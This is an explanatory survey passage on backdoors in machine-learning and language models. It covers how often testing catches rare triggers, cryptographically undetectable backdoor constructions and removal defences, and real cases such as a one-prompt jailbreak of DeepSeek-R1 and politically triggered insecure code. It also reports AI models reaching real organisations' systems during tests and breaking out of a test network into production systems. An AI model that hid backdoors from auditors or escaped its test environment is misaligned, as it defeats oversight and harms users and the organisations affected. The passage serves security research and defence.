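If a backdoor activates on one prompt in a million, a test with 3 million prompts would contain about three real activations. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one clean answer in a thousand, the tester would also have about 3,000 false alarms to check.

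p is the number the tester can most easily improve. Someone who suspects a certain topic and writes prompts about it might raise p from one in a million to one in a thousand, and would then need 3,000 prompts instead of 3 million. This works only if the suspected topic is roughly right.

### Dormancy and dependent prompts

If the backdoor is dormant, a is zero, so the chance of finding it is zero for every n, even if the tester knows the trigger and p is 1.

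If dormancy is imperfect, knowing the trigger becomes useful again. Suppose a half-poisoned system still produces the attacker's output on 1% of triggered inputs. A tester who has the trigger needs about 300 prompts to see that output, compared with about 300 million for a tester who has to wait for a one-in-a-million trigger to appear by chance.

The formula also fails when prompts resemble each other. Test writers often make thousands of prompts from a few templates, and a trigger in a template's fixed wording appears in all of its prompts or in none. If 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and the trigger occurs in one template in a thousand, treating the prompts as independent gives a 99.995% chance of including the trigger. The real chance is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, because the test contains only 100 independent draws. A fixed date in the system message is an extreme case, because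 the whole test then samples only one date.

### Counting combinations

A platform that hosts adapters could try to find dormant backdoors by testing adapters together. N adapters form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples, so 10,000 adapters form 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. The number of possible sets of any size is 2^10,000, which has 3,011 digits. On this basis Ding calls exhaustive checking before release computationally intractable.

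That is clearly true of all sets, but less clear for pairs. If one check takes a minute on one processor, checking all the pairs would take about 95 processor-years, which a large company could pay for. Checking all the triples would take about 317,000 processor-years. Once a platform had checked its existing pairs, each new upload would add only 10,000 more pairs, or about a week's work for one processor.

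Many pairs also don't need checking, because an adapter fits only the base model it was made for. If the 10,000 adapters were spread evenly over 20 base models, about 2.5 million pairs would remain. But users can load adapters at different strengths, so one check per pair may not be enough. Ding's measurements suggest that the colluding pair still works after small changes in strength. If so, a few settings would cover most of the range. A few harmful requests would expose Ding's pair, but a minute of testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor in a pair that also needs a rare trigger.

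A user who loads two adapters has only one combination to test, and a user who loads five still has only one, plus ten pairs to try if the result looks wrong. This is a good reply to the argument from combinations, provided that the user tests the system exactly as it will run, with the same compression, chat template and adapter strengths, and repeats the test after every change. Testing the finished system makes *a* greater than zero but doesn't change *p*, so a rare trigger remains just as rare.

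It also moves the work from a platform with staff and computers to users who may have neither. The platform can still do some of it. Ding suggests giving priority to risky combinations, and the obvious candidates are adapters that people often download together or whose descriptions suggest using them together. An attacker could recommend the combination elsewhere, but would then reach fewer people. Platforms could also collect reports of combinations that misbehave, so that one user's discovery can protect others.

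### Backdoors with a cryptographic key

More computing power would in principle solve the problems described so far, but an attacker can use cryptography to create triggers that no realistic amount of computing power will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a working model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly, and it could sell this service to applicants.

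They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one. For every test A that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the difference

| Pr[A accepts the honest model] − Pr[A accepts the backdoored model] |

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. The parameter n works like the length of a key. In the black-box version of the definition, the examiner can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the examiner also gets the weights.

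A simple construction in the paper shows why sampling inputs can fail to find a backdoor. The attacker divides the input's features into n groups and adds a check that each group has a certain parity, odd or even. The attacker picks the n parities at random, so any given input passes with probability 2^−n. With 128 groups, a tester would need about 10^39 inputs to find one that passes. The attacker can make any input pass by changing at most one feature in each group. But anyone who reads the network can see the parities and use the backdoor too.

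To prevent this, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues replace the parities with a digital signature. Signature schemes have a private key that creates signatures and a public key that only checks them. The attacker keeps the private key and builds the public one into the model, which treats part of each input as a possible signature:

output = the attacker's chosen answer, if the signature is valid

output = the clean model's answer, otherwise

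This works with any classifier and with models that predict a number. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. An examiner who can only submit inputs will never see a difference. One who has the weights might notice the signature check but couldn't produce a new input that passes it, even with a collection of the attacker's earlier inputs.

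They also prove that the attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the usual training method) doesn't change it at all. The backdoor would then survive any amount of fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning wouldn't change anything else either, and most users would notice that.

### When the examiner has the weights

Can any classifier carry a backdoor that stays undetectable when the examiner sees the weights? Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, raise the question of which classes of model allow undetectable backdoors. The 2022 proofs cover only two kinds of network in the white-box case, each with a single hidden layer. One of them computes

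h(x) = sign of Σ wi × cos( 2π( gi · x + bi ) )

The numbers gi and bi are chosen at random and stay fixed, while training sets only the weights wi. The attacker trains honestly on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of post-quantum cryptography. The proof for the other kind, a network of simple threshold-like units, assumes that a different problem is hard.

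This backdoor has two weaknesses. The attacker always adds the same key, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out a more basic weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key does, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

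Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, detecting backdoors is impossible for every classifier if the examiner sees only outputs, and for two simple kinds of network if the examiner sees everything. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under those assumptions is too broad a summary of these theorems. Quanta Magazine (2023) likewise described the focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour.

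### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box results to deep networks, though for a different kind of backdoor. An attacker with the key can turn any input into a different one that the model treats as almost the same, but can't choose an arbitrary output. This could produce a false match in a system that compares faces or products by their embeddings.

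The networks they consider have the form

F(x) = g(Ax)

where A is a table of random numbers with m rows and n columns. It turns an input of n numbers into a shorter list of m, and training never changes it. The attacker first picks a random list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z give almost the same output.

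An honestly drawn A very probably has such lists too, because there are 2^n candidates. Nobody can find one in a reasonable time if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The attacker knows one only because they chose z before generating A. An examiner with unlimited time could find a suitable z by trying every candidate, but this would prove little, since an honest model would probably have one too.

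The backdoored and honest models therefore have almost the same distribution, weights included. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the gap by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that any test could detect, however much computing it used. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

√(m / n)

This distance isn't zero, and they give a quick test that distinguishes honest models from backdoored ones about as well as the distance allows. The test adds up the squares of the entries in A, and the total is slightly too low on average in a backdoored model. If A makes its input 100 times shorter, the distance is around 0.1, and an examiner would classify a model correctly about 55% of the time. Cryptographers usually require a far smaller distance.

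The theorem requires that the model's first layer be random and frozen, that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range, and that the later layers roughly preserve distances. The last condition rules out most ordinary classifiers, because reducing a picture to ten labels does not preserve distances. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues instead trained an embedding model on small pictures of clothes. A simple classifier using its embeddings was about 89% accurate.

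In the demonstration, A turned 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is 0.57. At 0.57, the theorem hardly limits what an examiner could detect, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for future work. They also planted much stronger backdoors in smaller tables with 100 columns. The attacker's z gave Az a length of about 10^−10, while the shortest length that three search methods found without the key was 0.03. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests would still fail to detect them, but they haven't proved it.

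### Language models with locked triggers

A language model doesn't meet these conditions, since its first layer is normally a trained table of token embeddings. Two other lines of work come closer. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved a white-box result that includes language models. Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals little more than running it. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this method is far from practical and that even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in an ordinary language model would have good reason to reject the model, whether or not it hid a backdoor.

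Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, aim for a weaker, more practical property. They build a cryptographic check into a transformer so that nobody without the key can work out an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights. They don't claim that the check can't be found by someone who studies the weights.

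This would defeat scanners that rely on approximate triggers, because a cryptographic check rejects an almost correct signature just as it rejects a random one. Failed attempts therefore give no information about how close a search is to a valid signature.

### Why most poisoned models are easier to find

These existence proofs show that an attacker with enough control can build a model that certain tests can't expose, but they don't describe the models attackers usually get by adding bad examples to training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say that data poisoning probably doesn't meet their definition, because known methods can find its statistical traces. Someone who plants 250 documents in a web crawl can't design the circuit the model learns from them. The cryptographic attacker has to run the training, edit the weights, or at least supply the random numbers.

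A key also limits whom the attack can reach. An undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, or an examiner could find it by sampling enough of them. The attacker, or a customer of the attacker, therefore has to supply the input at the time of use. This works for loan fraud and would work for a prompt hidden in a web page that an agent reads, but not for a backdoor that ordinary users are supposed to activate by mentioning a topic or using the model after a certain date. Such a trigger has to be common enough for users to hit, so p can't be astronomically small for prompts like theirs.

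However, the gap between proofs and practice may be closing. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 on more realistic image classifiers. One gives a computational proof of undetectability for pre-trained models, and the other reports that its backdoor survived several defences in experiments.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. One option in the 2022 paper is for the company to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The client must also control or verify the random numbers, since the white-box attacker needs to change nothing else. This works when the client is only renting computers, but not when it also relies on the company to design the training, because then there is no agreed program to check.

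Another option is to add noise to each input several times and average the answers. This disables a backdoor that depends on a small, exact change to the input. But the noise must be larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that this gives no absolute protection.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, identify another way for an attacker to defeat the noise. An attacker who wants to control the answer for one input can also corrupt the answers for all of its neighbours. This barely changes the model's overall accuracy, and averaging over the neighbours then returns the attacker's answer. Their defence therefore queries the model on inputs far from the one in question.

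They explain the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gets a random 15% of its inputs wrong. To find x + y, pick a random number u and have the program compute

(x + u) + (y − u)

The result is still x + y, but the program never receives the original pair as input. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

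The same idea works for a model that predicts a number if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, at distances t and t′, and asks the model for its predictions f(x) and f(x′). Extending the line back to x* gives

prediction for x* = ( t′ f(x) − t f(x′) ) / ( t′ − t )

The defender repeats this and takes the median. The defender must choose the two points carefully so that each looks like a random ordinary input. The attacker can then influence the result only by corrupting a large share of ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test would show. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features, and the defender needs no labelled examples. By contrast, training a new linear model would take at least about as many examples as there are features.

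Extending a line a long way magnifies small errors, so the basic method needs a model about 20n times as accurate as the final prediction, where n is the number of features. An improved version reduces this requirement if the noise in the true data is harmless. For curved relationships described by a polynomial of degree d, the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million for 100 features and degree 3.

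All of these guarantees depend on the defender knowing something about the true answers, such as that they are nearly linear or, for yes-or-no questions, that they follow a short decision tree. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that if the answers have no pattern, querying a suspect model is no better than collecting about the same number of fresh examples and training a new one.

### How far this reaches generative models

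The sampling formula applies to any generator, as long as the tester can define a suspicious output. The signature backdoor should carry over as well, although the 2022 proof covers only models that output a label or a number. Its secrecy depends on signatures being hard to forge, and they are just as hard to forge when the model outputs a paragraph or a picture. So prompting alone can't rule out a backdoor in a generator either. But of the proofs described here that consider an examiner with access to the weights, only the obfuscation result covers language models, and none covers diffusion models.

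The removal methods don't transfer easily to generative models. A defender can work out the right answer to a sum from a model's answers to random other sums, but nobody knows how to do the same for an essay request. A generator also has many acceptable outputs for each prompt, though this may help the defender, who only needs an acceptable output that the attacker didn't choose. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study the related problem of malicious inputs to an unpoisoned model. They find that defending by detection and by mitigation are equivalent for classifiers, but for generative tasks they construct cases in which mitigation is possible and detection is not.

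## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Researchers built all the poisoned models described so far. Their experiments show what an attacker could do, but not whether anyone has done it. Matsuoka separates these questions by sorting evidence about attacks into four levels.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the mechanism on purpose and measured it | The *Sleeper Agents* models |
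| B | An unmodified, released system behaves in a way that matters for security, but nobody has established malicious intent | A published model that writes less secure code for some customers |
| C | Someone has confirmed a malicious file or a real compromise outside the laboratory | A shared file that attacks any computer that loads it |
| D | Someone asserts a capability or a motive without a reproducible observation | A claim that a developer planted the flaws deliberately |

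Each level applies to one step of an attack, and the levels for separate steps can't be combined into a level for the whole attack. If separate experiments show how to plant a backdoor, trigger it and spread it, each step is feasible, but nobody has observed the whole attack. The same is true if several real incidents each cover part of the attack. Matsuoka would assign Level C to the whole attack only after a single incident that included every step, with enough evidence to identify the cause.

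### Malicious files

The clearest real attacks involve no learned backdoor. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which in 2024 reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One gave a remote attacker control of the computer as soon as somebody loaded it. Another company, ReversingLabs, later described model packages that got past Hugging Face's scans. These files are Level C evidence only of ordinary malware.

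Malware in a model file runs before anyone has typed a prompt, with the permissions of the software that loads it. A learned backdoor can only change the model's output, so it needs an agent or a person to act on that output.

Precautions against programs hidden in model files can therefore be useless against a learned backdoor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators it accepts only secure file formats and checks model files against cryptographic hashes. A format that stores only numbers keeps programs out but lets a learned backdoor through. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, which doesn't help if the publisher's copy was already poisoned. DoorDash also treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which should do more against a learned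 backdoor.

Malicious agent skills are somewhat closer to backdoors. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a new task. In a 2026 study that Matsuoka describes, researchers examined 98,380 skills from two public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. Some stole data and others hijacked the agent. A single actor had made just over half of the malicious skills. This is also Level C, but the malicious instructions were in the skills and the models' weights were clean.

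### A public repository and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that somebody poisoned a released model concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model from January 2025. A jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator kept a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. When R1 came out, it dropped its safety rules after a single prompt that named Pliny and asked the model to free itself the way Pliny had freed others. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that the prompt worked without an internet connection. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository and call this a real case of data poisoning.

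They observed a prompt and R1's response to it, and inferred the rest. They didn't examine DeepSeek's training data, give the same prompt to a model trained without the repository, or report how often the prompt worked. They cite a prediction from July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits, but new models come out so often that such a prediction would be unlikely to fail.

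The prompt may also have been an ordinary jailbreak, since it is an open request for the model to break its rules. Even if the repository was in R1's training data, the model may only have learned who Pliny was and what a "liberated" answer looks like, as it learned many other things from the web. That would be a worrying effect of training on public text, but not quite a planted rule that links a trigger to an attacker's output. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would have been an easy first test.

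Pliny gave a different explanation for a similar success at about the same time. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said that the attack on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max used the model's search tool to fetch instructions that Pliny had put on the internet months earlier. This is prompt injection, although some observers called it poisoning too. If R1 had no internet connection, as reported, the attack on it could not have worked this way, but it could still have been an ordinary jailbreak.

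Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny backdoored R1, and they use the case to argue that such attacks are already happening. Their source is Figueroa and Pliny's account, so they add no new evidence. On Matsuoka's scale, R1's behaviour is a Level B observation and the poisoning is a hypothesis. This is plausible, given that 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, but DeepSeek would have to open its training data to settle it.

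### Political words and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike studied the same model more carefully in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave R1 fifty programming tasks and changed only a phrase in the system message about who the code was for. They tried 121 versions of this phrase, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and ran each task five times per version, 30,250 prompts in total. They ran the downloaded weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

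19% of R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt had no added phrase, compared with 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the two figures give 43%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each version of the phrase had 250 prompts, so 27.2% is 68 programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 prompts, a rough calculation suggests that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 35 comparisons. CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons, and it mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing, because chance differences would not tend to fall on the subjects that the Chinese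 government considers sensitive.

Another source of uncertainty is the language model that judged whether the code was vulnerable. Its verdicts were right 91% of the time on 85 samples that a person had also scored. That is too few samples to tell whether the judge makes more mistakes on code for some customers than for others. If it does, the results could show a difference between customers where there is none.

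R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In some of these, it wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning, then answered with a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike used no outside filter, the refusal must come from the weights. This is selective activation in a released model, and it was probably trained in deliberately, but users can see the refusal, and Chinese rules on AI content are an obvious reason for it.

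CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know why the code got worse, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the government's line taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers often showed an even stronger bias, so the association may pass between models unintentionally.

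CrowdStrike's result is therefore Level B. Some readers went further. For example, the headline of a brief from the think tank FDD, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), suggests intent, which CrowdStrike thought unlikely.

### Newer tests of released models

In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and one American model. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports that when the code was for a US federal agency, vulnerabilities rose by 130% in code from one Chinese model, rose by 20% and 5% in code from two others, and stayed flat in code from the fourth. They fell by 18% in code from the American model.

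Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 of them because of refusals. Five models, eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions make 1,080 combinations, so each combination averaged less than one scored run. Booz Allen repeated the key tests up to 15 times, which makes those results more reliable, but the 5% and 18% changes could easily be noise. It also states that the models "did not generate backdoors". This seems to refer to secret entrances in the code the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether the models' own weights contained backdoors.

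*SecDrift* (2026) tested wording about different industries and found that it had no consistent effect on security, though the choice of model did have one. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation that mentioning any customer makes code worse, whatever the politics. The evidence doesn't extend to R1, which produced code for only 43% of the prompts.

Counts of "incidents" can include tests like these. In OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an automatic monitor classified the Booz Allen study as an AI incident, partly because of possible harm to American companies. Nobody had reported an attack through the code, so the study is still Level B on Matsuoka's scale.

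### The congressional report

The chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had questioned three companies, received classified briefings and consulted AI developers. The report's fifth finding is that the behaviour and security of these models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

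That warning about testing is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has found a backdoor. Uren calls the treatment of specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that hard-to-detect risks are a problem with any AI system, wherever it was made. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the main findings and recommendations and mentions no discovered backdoor.

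The more concrete material concerns other problems. The committees drew on a September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory was about Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones. The committees also cite breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks didn't need to be running the model themselves for the attacker to use it against them.

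The report's classified annex might contain stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it, so it can't strengthen the public case. In August, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarised reporting by Viola Zhou of the magazine Rest of World, who found no publicly documented security backdoor in any major Chinese model. Matsuoka advises judging each file by its history and behaviour, because a developer's nationality is not evidence of a backdoor, and somebody else may have altered the copy a user downloads.

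### What nobody has reported

Matsuoka worries most about an attack in which many agents carry a dormant rule in their weights, memory or skills. A common signal activates the rule, and the agents use their normal permissions to delete files and backups across many organisations. Matsuoka looked for public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that included all these steps.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft likewise had not seen attackers use Lazarus, its method of planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons. This is limited reassurance, since Microsoft had only just published the method. Attackers could have thought of it earlier, but to find out, someone would have to compare suspect models with their original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, also warned that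 no scan can prove a model safe.

### Few attacks, or few discoveries

How much does the lack of cases tell us? Suppose that attackers have released N poisoned models and that each has the same independent chance d of public discovery. The chance that nobody has reported any of them is

(1 − d)^N

This calculation has the same form as the one for test prompts. If each backdoor has probability d of being discovered, finding no cases rules out, at 95% confidence, only totals above roughly 3/d poisoned models. That limit is about 30 if people discover one backdoor in ten, and about 3,000 if they discover one in a thousand. Nobody has measured d, and a backdoor's designer tries to make it as small as possible.

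d is probably low. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes, which R1 made in 19% of its programs when the prompt contained no political phrase. If a backdoor made an agent leak passwords, the leak would look like the result of a prompt injection. Matsuoka cites a NIST test in which injected instructions got agents based on a later version of R1 to attempt such a leak in 37% of trials, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 agents. An investigator who found a leak from an R1 agent would reasonably suspect injected text first, and might never examine the weights.

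Victims can also miss the attack. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models' hacking abilities and found six in which a model had reached the systems of real organisations. Two of the organisations it contacted had not noticed. These intrusions resulted from faulty test setups, not a backdoor, but they show that even an active break-in can go unreported until the party responsible discloses it.

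Alternatively, there may be few attacks because attackers have easier options. A malicious file or skill requires no training run and works as soon as someone installs it. A learned backdoor has to survive further training, reach a useful victim, and wait for a trigger inside an agent with enough permissions to do harm. Agents with broad permissions are also fairly new. Until recently, most backdoored language models could only have produced bad text, so criminals would have had little reason to create them.

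Serious damage doesn't require a backdoor either. During another test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test network and into Hugging Face's production systems, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Nobody had planted a hidden rule in the models, which were pursuing the goal of the test with some safeguards switched off. An attacker who can get similar results from a clean model has less need of a poisoned one, unless they want access to a particular company's agents months from now.

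The lack of reported cases is better evidence against some attacks than others. Thousands of agents deleting files on the same day would be hard to miss, even if investigators at first blamed the wrong cause, so we can be fairly confident that this hasn't happened. A backdoor that leaks a few documents from one company could have been in use for a year without anyone recognising it. If an attacker has planted a backdoor but not yet used it, there is no damage to investigate, so only examining the model itself could reveal it.
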